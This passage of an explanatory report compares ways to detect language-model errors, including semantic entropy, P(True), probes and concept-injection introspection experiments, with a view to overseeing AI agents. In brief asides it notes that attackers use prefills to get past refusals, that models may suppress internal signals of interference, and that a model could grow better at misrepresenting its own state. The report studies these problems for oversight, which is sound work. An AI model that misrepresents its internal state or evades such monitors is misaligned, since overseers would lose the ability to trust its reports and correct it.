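Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, separating the errors that repeated from those that did not. Averaging the results over the four models and two sets of questions gives these AUROCs:

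| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's judgement of its answer, P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe on the model's activations | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best of the three methods that need no training to the worst on the second group of errors. This is partly because Tan and colleagues chose those errors for having answers that agreed. Correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the method can rate them as more suspicious than the errors, and its score can fall below 0.5.

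P(True), a method in which the model is asked whether a given answer is true, also did worse on self-consistent errors, with scores from 0.53 to 0.75. So a model's judgement of a specific answer contains some information that the spread of its answers lacks, but that judgement is less accurate when the model keeps making the same error. The probe did better than either method, although it had to be trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

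Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues combined the probe with a second one that used another model's activations as that model processed the same answer. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86.

Semantic entropy's AUROC falls as the share of self-consistent errors rises. AUROC averages over the defective cases, so if the sound answers are the same, the score for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the scores for self-consistent errors and for other errors. With the figures in the table, semantic entropy would score about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were.

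Among newer models, larger ones may repeat a greater share of their errors across samples, which would make semantic entropy worse at detecting those errors. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Averaged over four sets of questions, the scores are 0.66 for the full model, 0.69 for mini and 0.70 for nano. On Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75. A growing share of repeated errors would produce the decline with size in the GPT-4.1 models, but the decline is small, and differences in which questions each model got wrong could also explain it.

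*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows that repeated answers to a question can vary little in correctness. It describes ten answers from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 questions. All ten were correct on 48.2% of the questions, and about 15% had a mixture of right and wrong answers. On the other 36.5%, all ten were wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. Some of those failures would still show up as disagreement, because the wrong answers to a question did not necessarily match.

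### When a model judges its own proposal

P(True) lies somewhere between a self-consistency check and a reaction. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first answers a question. The experimenter then gives it a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to (A), so the model does not have to state its confidence in words or numbers.

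The largest model tested had 52 billion parameters. Answers that it rated more than 50% likely to be correct were far more often correct than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. But without examples, its ratings were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Showing it 20 examples of judged answers improved its calibration more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

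Kadavath and colleagues improved the judgements further by showing the model some alternatives. In their illustration, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" that the model had sampled:

| Sampled answer | Times |
|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 2 |
| James Monroe | 1 |
| John Adams | 1 |
| George Washington | 1 |

The prompt then gives James Monroe as a possible answer, and the model must judge whether it is true. A self-consistency check on these samples would return Jefferson, the correct answer, with a confidence of only 0.4 and an entropy of 1.33 nats. With the list in its context, the model can use the repetition of Jefferson and also compare the names with what it has learned about the presidents. Seeing the samples improved its judgements significantly on tasks with short answers, but less on programming and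 on mathematics problems with written-out solutions. Kadavath and colleagues noted that the method resembles self-consistency, except that they showed the samples to the model instead of judging the agreement themselves.

The counterfactual test can separate the influence of the proposed answer from that of the listed alternatives. If an experimenter keeps the list of ideas and changes the proposed answer from Monroe to Jefferson, any change in P(True) is a response to the proposal. The experimenter can also keep Monroe as the proposal and change the list, in which case any change is a response to the alternatives. A model that then rated Monroe lower simply because Jefferson appeared more often would be doing a self-consistency check within its own context.

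P(True) is also a doubtful case of introspective reactivity because the model judges the answer in a new prompt, which makes this fresh-context review. This may have made little difference in 2022, since Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models without chat training and noted that these typically have no explicit way to distinguish their own text from someone else's. However, they found that models of every size judged answers from smaller models more easily. A capable model tends to find an answer it has just produced plausible, which makes errors in that answer harder to spot.

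Later comparisons give mixed results on whether P(True) beats sampling. To help P(True), Farquhar and colleagues included ten alternative answers and up to 20 judged examples in the prompt. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, its AUROC still averaged only 0.698, against 0.790 for semantic entropy. However, P(True) appeared to improve with model size, and no model in that comparison had more than 70 billion parameters. On claims from biographies written by GPT-4, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, but accuracy after rejecting the 20% of claims ranked worst was slightly higher with P(True).

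### Agreement, token probabilities and stated confidence

An overseer with access to the model's token probabilities may not need to draw samples. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compares several confidence scores on factual questions, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Confidence calculated from the first token of a single answer had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning across several samples and 0.700 for confidence the model stated in words.

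The first two scores are close because they estimate much the same thing. When an answer is only a name, the first-token probabilities already show how the model's answers would be distributed, and repeated sampling estimates the same distribution. Neither score measures a reaction, since both can be calculated without the model processing its finished answer.

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares uncertainty estimation methods on 12 models that process both images and text. On long, open-ended answers, methods based on sampling and meaning had the highest AUROCs, and they beat token-based methods by a wider margin than on any other task. Stated confidence remained close to chance.

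The ranking of the methods changes again with other tasks. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about tables. Stated confidence and P(True) scored between 0.52 and 0.57, barely better than guessing, while self-consistency and semantic entropy scored about 0.75 using five samples each. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which tests models that process audio, reports that semantic entropy and P(True) generally outperformed scores based on token probabilities. On its trustworthiness tests, the results depended more on the model and the task.

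In one comparison, semantic entropy performed clearly worse than the probability of the whole answer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, on four tasks with Llama-2-13B-Chat, semantic entropy scored 0.48 to 0.59 and the probability of the whole answer scored 0.59 to 0.76. Farquhar and colleagues also tested this model, but found that semantic entropy performed stably across model families and sizes, at 0.78 to 0.81. Because both teams tested the same model, the difference must come from the tasks, the grading of the answers or how each team applied the method. A developer therefore cannot assume that a score from one setting will hold in another.

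Stated confidence does badly in most of these comparisons. Steyvers and Peters report the same pattern in earlier work, with token probabilities usually separating right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. One reason is that models often state the same high confidence every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave ratings at the top of the scale on 97.7% of questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while the entropy of its token probabilities on a single pass scored 0.701.

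A model can report more about an answer than its confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that ratings of effort were most useful on tasks that needed reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence were more useful on tasks that needed recall. They also trained a statistical model to predict failure from all seven ratings. On standard tasks, this raised the AUROC over confidence alone by an average of 0.05 for proprietary models and 0.11 for open ones. On hard tasks, the average gains were 0.11 and 0.17. Averaging the ratings instead made the predictions worse, so the gain depended on training with answers already known to be right or wrong. Comparisons that use only confidence may therefore underestimate how informative a model's reports can be.

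### Costs, and actions that cannot be repeated

Self-consistency checks take a lot of compute because every sample is another full answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* puts the compute for semantic entropy at 6 times that for stated confidence with five samples, and 11 times with ten. Comparing the samples adds less compute. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but a small model can compare them, and an answer that matches one member of a group doesn't need comparing with the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, since most of the gain in accuracy comes from the early samples.

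Reactions take less computation than a self-consistency check. A spontaneous "Wait" adds only the tokens the model writes, and P(True) without alternatives needs one short additional prompt. The first-token score needs no extra text, but many commercial model providers don't give customers the probabilities it requires.

Actions present a harder problem for a self-consistency check than the extra computation does. If an agent is about to delete a folder, software can sample ten versions of its next command and compare them before running any. After the folder is deleted, another sample would start from a different situation, so it could no longer show what the agent might have done in the original one. Repeating the action itself requires a copy of the whole environment, which may be possible for a folder of files but not for a payment or an email that someone has already read.

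Even comparing proposals is difficult, because agreement is harder to define for actions than for answers. Wang and colleagues' method requires a fixed set of possible answers or a measure of whether two outputs agree. An agent might reasonably begin a task by reading the instructions, running the tests or listing the files, so ten runs could split among these without anything being wrong. Two commands that differ by one character, meanwhile, could have very different effects.

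The cost also grows with the length of the task. Drawing ten proposals at each of 30 steps produces 300 proposals instead of 30. To learn where each proposal leads, the software would have to follow ten branches after the first step, 100 after the second and 1,000 after the third. An overseer could save money by checking only the steps that look irreversible, but would first need a reliable way to identify them.

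A reaction requires no second run, so it is available even after an action that nobody can repeat. An agent that has sent a payment to the wrong account can still report the mistake, which may help someone limit the damage but comes too late to prevent it. To prevent it, the overseer has to make the software wait before running the command the agent has written. During that wait, the agent can react to the command, and the software can still draw alternatives. But if the agent consistently proposes the same harmful command, the alternatives will all agree. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not address models that are systematically wrong or misleading because of their training.

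## Whether the model senses its own state or rereads its text

An agent that questions a command it has just written may be reacting to the text or to its stored activations, and it could word its doubt the same way in either case. To find out which, researchers change a model's activations without changing its text and see whether its answers change.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria:

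- Accuracy: the description is true. Models often fail here, for example by claiming knowledge they do not have.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" may only be repeating its training.
- Internality: the state influences the description from inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written.
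- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered something about its state before or while it reports it, so that the report is more than the state spilling into words.

The internality criterion excludes any reaction based only on rereading. For example, a model might reread its replies, find them out of character and conclude that someone has tricked it into bypassing its safety training. It may be right, but its evidence comes from the transcript. The same is true of a model that rereads "17 times 24 is 398", redoes the calculation and writes "Wait". Lindsey calls this kind of ability pseudo-introspective, though he accepts that it is important and useful in practice. "Wait" alone doesn't describe an internal state, so the criteria apply only if the model adds something like "I was unsure of that figure when I wrote it".

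To illustrate the last criterion, suppose an experimenter stimulates the part of a model that drives it to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model answers, "I am thinking about love." This is accurate, and the stimulation caused it internally. But the model may have begun the sentence as it usually would, then said "love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. Lindsey therefore asks questions that the word itself cannot answer, such as whether the model notices any unexpected thoughts. Answering "yes" requires a further step beyond the impulse to say "love". He regards success on such questions as indirect evidence for a metacognitive representation, and does not claim to have found one.

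### Injecting a concept

An experimenter who wants to check a model's account of its state has to know what that state is. Concept injection puts a known pattern there. To get a pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a Claude model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation:

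$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $a_{\text{bread}}$ is the recorded activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average for the other words, $h$ is the model's activation in the new conversation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection.

In the new conversation, the user tells the model that the experimenter can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The model's turn contains only "Ok." The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers. Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept.

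This required order is meant to enforce internality. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. The model reacted correctly and spontaneously to its own output, but the stray word was enough to prompt that reaction. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses Golden Gate Claude to make the same contrast. In that earlier demonstration, the company injected the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge into a model, which then talked about the bridge incessantly and seemed unaware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly.

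Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way up the model. Other Claude models did worse. At low strengths the models usually failed to detect the concept, and at high strengths it dominated their answers. With "dust" injected, for instance, one answer described a speck of dust as if it were there.

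None of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. But a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would also produce no false alarms in 100 trials about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. The difference between 0% and 3% is large when the event is rare. If this kind of interference affected one conversation in 1,000, a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 3% would produce about 150 false alarms for every correct detection.

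An injection might also just make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey tested this with 20 questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and the injections did not increase the number of yeses. The model might instead say "yes" because this lets it talk about the injected concept, so Lindsey told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

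The explanation at the start of the conversation mattered a lot. When Lindsey left it out and only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Overseers could rarely provide such an explanation, because they would have to know what kind of disturbance to describe.

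### A word the model did not choose

In the experiments described so far, the model reported on a disturbance, not on anything it had written. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words is closer to introspective reactivity. The user asks what word the model thinks of when it reads a line, such as one about a crooked painting. The experimenter then prefills the model's answer with an unrelated word, "bread". In the next turn, the user asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude models usually say it was an accident.

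They could do this from the text alone, since bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. So Lindsey repeated the trial but injected the concept of bread while the model processed the line about the painting, before the prefilled word. The text was the same, but Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as its own. In one transcript it claimed to have been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after the line about the painting.

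Unlike in the ordinary counterfactual test, the text $x$ stays fixed here and only the stored state changes, from $s$ to $s'$. With $D$ for disowning the word, the effect of the state is

$$\Delta_s = P(D \mid x, s) - P(D \mid x, s')$$

A positive value means that the injection made the model less likely to disown the word, which rereading the same text cannot explain.

Lindsey measured how often the model disowned the prefilled word across 50 pairs of sentences and words. He calls this the apology rate and charts it without stating the percentages. In Opus 4.1, the rate fell significantly when he injected the matching concept at layers slightly past the middle of the model. He compared this with two baselines, one with no injection and one with an injected concept unrelated to the prefilled word. To compare models, he measured each one's largest reduction against whichever baseline had the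 lower apology rate. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the largest reductions, and many of the other models had smaller ones. The concept had to be present before the prefilled word, because the rate did not fall in the same way when he injected it afterward, during the user's question.

One grading rule may make acceptance look more common than it was. Lindsey did not count a response as an apology if the model first claimed the word and then took the claim back. The model does this in one of his two sample transcripts, giving a reason for "bread" and then backing away from it.

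Anthropic interprets the experiment as evidence that the model refers back to what it had planned to say, and is not "just re-reading what it said". The data do not establish that the model refers back to a plan. The injection changes the model's stored representation of the sentence, so the model might also arrive at "bread" by returning to that representation and working out afresh which word it suggests, without any record of a plan. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence word for word, to make sure that the injection had not overwritten the text. But the model could pass this check even if the sentence now seemed more related to bread. The experiment therefore does not show how far the model's answer depends on a stored intention rather than on recomputing from the input.

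The injection also made the model's answer less accurate. The experimenter wrote "bread" with or without the injection, so "it was an accident" was always the better answer. A model that relied only on the visible mismatch would have kept giving that answer. Opus 4.1 drew on its stored state instead, so its answer fitted its altered activations but was wrong about where the word had come from. Access to internal state improves a reaction only when that state accurately reflects what happened.

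Lindsey suggests that attention could check whether the word in the model's turn matches the word the model had earlier predicted. The first would supply the query and the second the key, and a poor match would lead the model to disown the word in its turn. This is speculation, but such a mechanism would help a model detect prefills that attackers use to get past its refusals. Newer Claude models do recognise some longer prefills, though this does not show that they use stored state to do it.

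The layer that worked best for the prefilled word differed from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. If so, a model that does well on one of these tests may not do well on the other, and neither result would be much evidence of how it reacts to an arithmetic mistake.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

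A model that detects an injected thought and correctly names it seems to know what is in its own state. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that it may know much less. They repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts, and counted only the answers that were coherent enough to interpret. The ranges below cover the different layers at which they injected the concepts:

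| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injected thought | 3.6% to 53.9% | 4.3% to 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0.7% to 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

If the models could sense part of an injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, they often guessed "apple", whatever the concept was, and Qwen's other wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When a model does name the right concept, it does so because the injection also pushes it to talk about that concept.

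They tested this by prefilling the model's first turn with the injected concept, so that it read "Bread." instead of "Ok." The prefill improved the models' naming of the concept more than their detection of the injection. In Qwen, the largest improvement at any layer was 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection, and in Llama it was 9.3 and 7.8. In another experiment, Qwen named the concept far less often when the injection stopped before the answer began.

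The prefilled word also provides some evidence on rereading. Without an injection, the models still did not report an injected thought, even though their own turn contained an unexplained word. The reports must therefore have depended at least partly on the activations.

Some of the apparent detection still came from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this was less common. Even at one of those layers, with a high injection strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than it made either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its reports, but the raw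 detection rates overstate how much is left to explain.

Lindsey's results fit this account fairly well. He also injected random patterns that did not correspond to any word. At a higher strength, Opus 4.1 reported these in 9 of 100 trials and named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" that had no discernible connection to the patterns. He suspected that the model was making up the words but allowed that the detection might be genuine. His 20% figure includes only trials in which the model named the right concept, so if Lederman and Mahowald are right, it reflects both the detection that something was wrong and a separate push towards the right word.

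If so, an overseer would treat the model's alarm separately from its explanation. A report such as "Something is wrong with my last step" could be worth investigating even when the reason the model then gives is only a guess, like "apple".

### An unusual state or an unusual prompt

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask what such an alarm detects and set two requirements for introspection in a strong sense. The report must require privileged access, so nobody should be able to produce it from the input alone. It must also come from second-order computation, in which one part of the model represents something about another part's state. A program could meet the first requirement without the second. If it printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeded a threshold, its reports could be reliable and depend on information that nobody else has,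 without the program representing its own state as a state.

Singh and colleagues first examined two lines of research in which models predict facts about their own activations, and found that passing these tests does not require privileged access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues had labelled sentences about everyday behaviour according to the activations they produced in a model. The model saw some labelled examples and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the model processes it. When the labels came from the main direction in which the activations varied, these classifiers matched or beat the model. Another set of labels came from a probe trained to separate ethical from unethical behaviour. Singh and colleagues retrained this probe on shuffled answers, so that it still measured a feature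 of the activations, but one unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

The other line of research looked at conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims, for instance that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations, sorted these measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time for the answer it had learned and 54% for the answer in the prompt. Classifiers that received only the two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", with no indication of a conflict, scored 49% to 50% for the learned answer and 55% to 57% for the prompt's answer. The models may therefore have been predicting their activations from the words, as an outside observer could.

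These classifiers do not count against concept injection, because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects anything. Singh and colleagues accept that the method therefore tests privileged access by design. They object that in Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so the model could have been detecting either the unusual state or the alteration. They added trials in which they left the activations unaltered and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by the word.

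The experiment covered five open models. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported anything. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often described the manipulated prompts as injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 48.5% of trials with a manipulated prompt, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 32.9% and 35.8%.

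It is debatable whether these answers were mistakes, because the models could only choose between an injected thought and nothing at all. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, prompt manipulation. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

| What the experimenters did | Model says nothing happened | Model says injected thought | Model says prompt manipulation |
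|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model clearly reacted to the injections, since it said that nothing had happened in only 21.5% of those trials. But when it reported interference, it named the right kind only 52% of the time. With a manipulated prompt it named the right kind 62% of the time, but it blamed the prompt even more often, 66% of the time, when it reported interference and nothing had happened (top row).

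Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports are compatible with a general sensitivity to irregularity. The table does not fully fit a purely general sensitivity either, because the model missed most of the manipulated prompts even though they were highly irregular and in plain view. It also chose "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt. Its answers seem to contain some information about the source, though too little to rely on, and the results varied widely by concept and wording.

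The layer may also matter. Singh and colleagues used the layer that gave the most accurate detection, which in Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2, close to the input. Lindsey's best layer was about two-thirds of the way up. A change near the input passes through nearly all of the model's processing, much as a change in the words would, so the two may be especially hard for a model to tell apart. Outside researchers can't run the three-option test on the models that did best in the original experiment, because Anthropic doesn't give them access to those models' layers.

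Singh and colleagues do not claim to have shown that models cannot introspect. They expect that a model could be trained to separate the two kinds of interference, and they point out that a model might pass the test without second-order computation. They suggest looking for stronger evidence in the form of an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model uses, for example to express more doubt.

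Of the two requirements, privileged access matters more to an overseer. Without it, the model's report adds nothing that a careful reader of the text could not find. Second-order computation matters less directly, because a mechanism can give useful warnings without representing the model's own state. But it could affect how far those warnings can be trusted in new situations. A mechanism that responds only to unusually large activations would miss a mistake that doesn't produce them, whereas one that represented "my processing has gone wrong" might catch it.

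### Signals that do not reach the answer

Training has a large effect on whether models can detect injected thoughts. Lindsey found that base models often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and did no better than chance overall. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), also found that base models do not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The ability appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, even in models that had skipped the usual earlier stage of training on example conversations.

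Other parts of chat training may hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed a model's tendency to refuse requests, its success rate rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They saw similar results in four more models. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models did better in versions Anthropic had trained not to refuse. These models may have learned to deny having inner states regardless of what their activations contain.

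The activations themselves support this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about an injection appears in a model's middle layers and then weakens in the last few, before the model chooses a word. In trials where Lederman and Mahowald's models denied detecting anything, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the late layers then suppressed it. Injections lowered the same ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was no, so they were not simply pushing the models towards "yes".

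A missing report is therefore weak evidence that the model detected nothing. An overseer with access to the activations might learn more by measuring the middle layers than by asking the model. Training could also make a model report more or less often without changing what it detects, just as training changes how often models write "Wait".

Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate monitoring process inside the model, and they cite the work of Macar and colleagues as a first step towards it. Even a complete account of how models detect injected concepts would not show whether they use the same process in ordinary conversations. Training does not include injected concepts, so the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. Lindsey and Anthropic suggest that it might detect inconsistencies in normal processing. That would make it relevant to everyday mistakes, but nobody has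 yet shown this.

### Training models to report internal facts

Researchers can also train models to report checkable facts about themselves. Rivera and Africa trained Qwen2.5-32B to detect injected concepts, and according to Singh and colleagues, it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Training can therefore raise the low detection rates seen in models without this training. But it may have added a mechanism for this one task, which would not help the model recognise any other problem.

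Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to a model's reasons, in an experiment that Singh and colleagues consider the most carefully controlled positive result so far. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things such as flats, refrigerators and holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The experimenters had randomly set how much weight each person gave to five attributes, but the training examples showed only the resulting choices. They then asked the models, in a separate conversation, how heavily they weighed each attribute.

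The models' reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. The trained models could not have guessed these weights from common sense, since the reports of untrained models had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with them. The trained models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that this training had not covered. They also rose for preferences that the models had before the experiment, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

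This shows that training on checkable reports can improve reports about other things, but not that the models observe themselves making a choice. As Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have learned a fact about their preferences during training, which they later recall like any other fact. A report based on that fact would describe what a model tends to do, and could be wrong about why it did something on a particular occasion.

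An overseer would most like reports about things that are hard to check, such as whether an agent took a shortcut on purpose. Training needs correct answers, so developers have to use easier cases and hope that honesty and accuracy carry over to the harder ones. Lindsey adds that a model with better access to its own state might also become better at misrepresenting it. He expects researchers may then need separate tools to validate what models say about themselves.

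### When another reader would do

A correction based only on rereading is still useful to the user. But another model reading the same text could make the same correction, and that model's judgement would not depend on the system that made the mistake.

Song and colleagues define introspection as a process that gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses equal or less computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. Lindsey quotes this definition with approval. Some proposed uses of introspection look weaker by this standard. Anthropic suggests that even unreliable introspection could help a model recognise that someone has got past its safety training. But a model can also recognise this from its own strange replies, and in that case a separate monitor reading the conversation has the same evidence.

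The model's own reaction would add information if it revealed something the text leaves out, for example that the model sampled 398 despite giving 408 a much higher probability. An overseer who can see the token probabilities already has that information, and one who can see the activations may do better still with a trained probe, as in the comparison by Tan and colleagues. An overseer who can see only the text has the most to gain from introspection. They can test whether it helps by giving the same text to a fresh-context reviewer and counting the real defects that only the original model reported.

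## What happens when a model revises its own answer

To revise an answer successfully, a model must detect that something is wrong, locate the error and correct it. Suppose a model writes that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 58, and that the total is 398. It might fail to detect that the total is wrong, detect that but locate the error in the addition, or find the faulty line but change 58 to 78 instead of 68.

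### Noticing, locating and repairing

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these steps separately. Li had three models solve 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K and kept the wrong solutions. In separate prompts, Li then asked each model to say whether its solution was correct, to check and correct it, and to check and correct it with a hint about where the error was. In a last test, each model had up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

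| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Model said the solution was wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Corrected it when asked to check | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Corrected it with a hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |
| Corrected it within three rounds | 20.0% | 67.9% | 60.8% |

GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors and corrected about a quarter. Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected. Li suggests that some models correct errors "accidentally", by solving the problem again without identifying the original mistake.

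Li tested only wrong solutions, so the table has no false-alarm rates. GPT-3.5 may simply have tended to call any solution wrong. The three-round results have the same weakness, because the models had several chances to correct a wrong answer but never started with a right one that they could have changed to a wrong one.

DeepSeek made the fewest errors and repaired the smallest share of them. Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make arithmetic slips that are easier to fix. This is plausible, but DeepSeek repaired 5 of only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the other two models' rates, so the difference may be due to chance. The models also classified their own errors, which is a doubtful way to identify the causes.

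The hints came from the models' own guesses about which step was faulty. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, although DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8. For the other two, a wrong guess may have directed attention to a correct step.

Telling a model exactly where its mistake is has a different effect. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first mistake in solutions to four of the five tasks, with almost perfect agreement, and software marked most of the solutions to the fifth. In one solution, PaLM 2 drops the word "hypochlorite" from its list at the fourth step.

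Tyen and colleagues asked five models to locate the mistake, if there was one, in step-by-step solutions. GPT-4 did best, giving the right location or correctly reporting no mistake in 52.9% of cases. When prompted to reason about each step, it scored 90.7% on tracking shuffled objects but 10.3% on logical deduction. Prompts that asked for more checking also made models more likely to report mistakes in correct solutions. But when the researchers told the models where the mistake was, their final answers improved on all five tasks, and few answers that had been right became wrong.

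In these tests, models therefore had more trouble finding the error than fixing it. But PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, so the other models were reviewing text they had not written, and a model may be less likely to correct an error in its own turn than in a user's. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also struggle to find the first error in a student's solution, even when they are given a correct solution for comparison.

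A model may fail to notice an error because the processing that produced it looks normal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that when a model produces a falsehood from a learned association, its internal processing resembles ordinary factual recall. If so, a later step would have little to detect. But a probe trained by Tan and colleagues found many errors that models repeated every time, so the activations are sometimes informative.

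### The condition for a benefit

Even a model that repairs many errors can lose accuracy if it also spoils right answers. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. After revision, a fraction $1-h$ of the right answers survive, and a fraction $c$ of the wrong ones have become right:

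$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)c$$

Subtracting $a$ gives the change in accuracy, $(1-a)c - ah$, which is positive only if

$$\frac{h}{c} < \frac{1-a}{a}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly ($a = 0.80$), then revises its answers and corrects a quarter of its errors ($c = 0.25$), which is 5 answers. If revision also makes 5% of the correct answers wrong ($h = 0.05$), the model loses 4 answers and its accuracy rises to 0.81. If $h = 0.10$, it loses 8 and its accuracy falls to 0.77.

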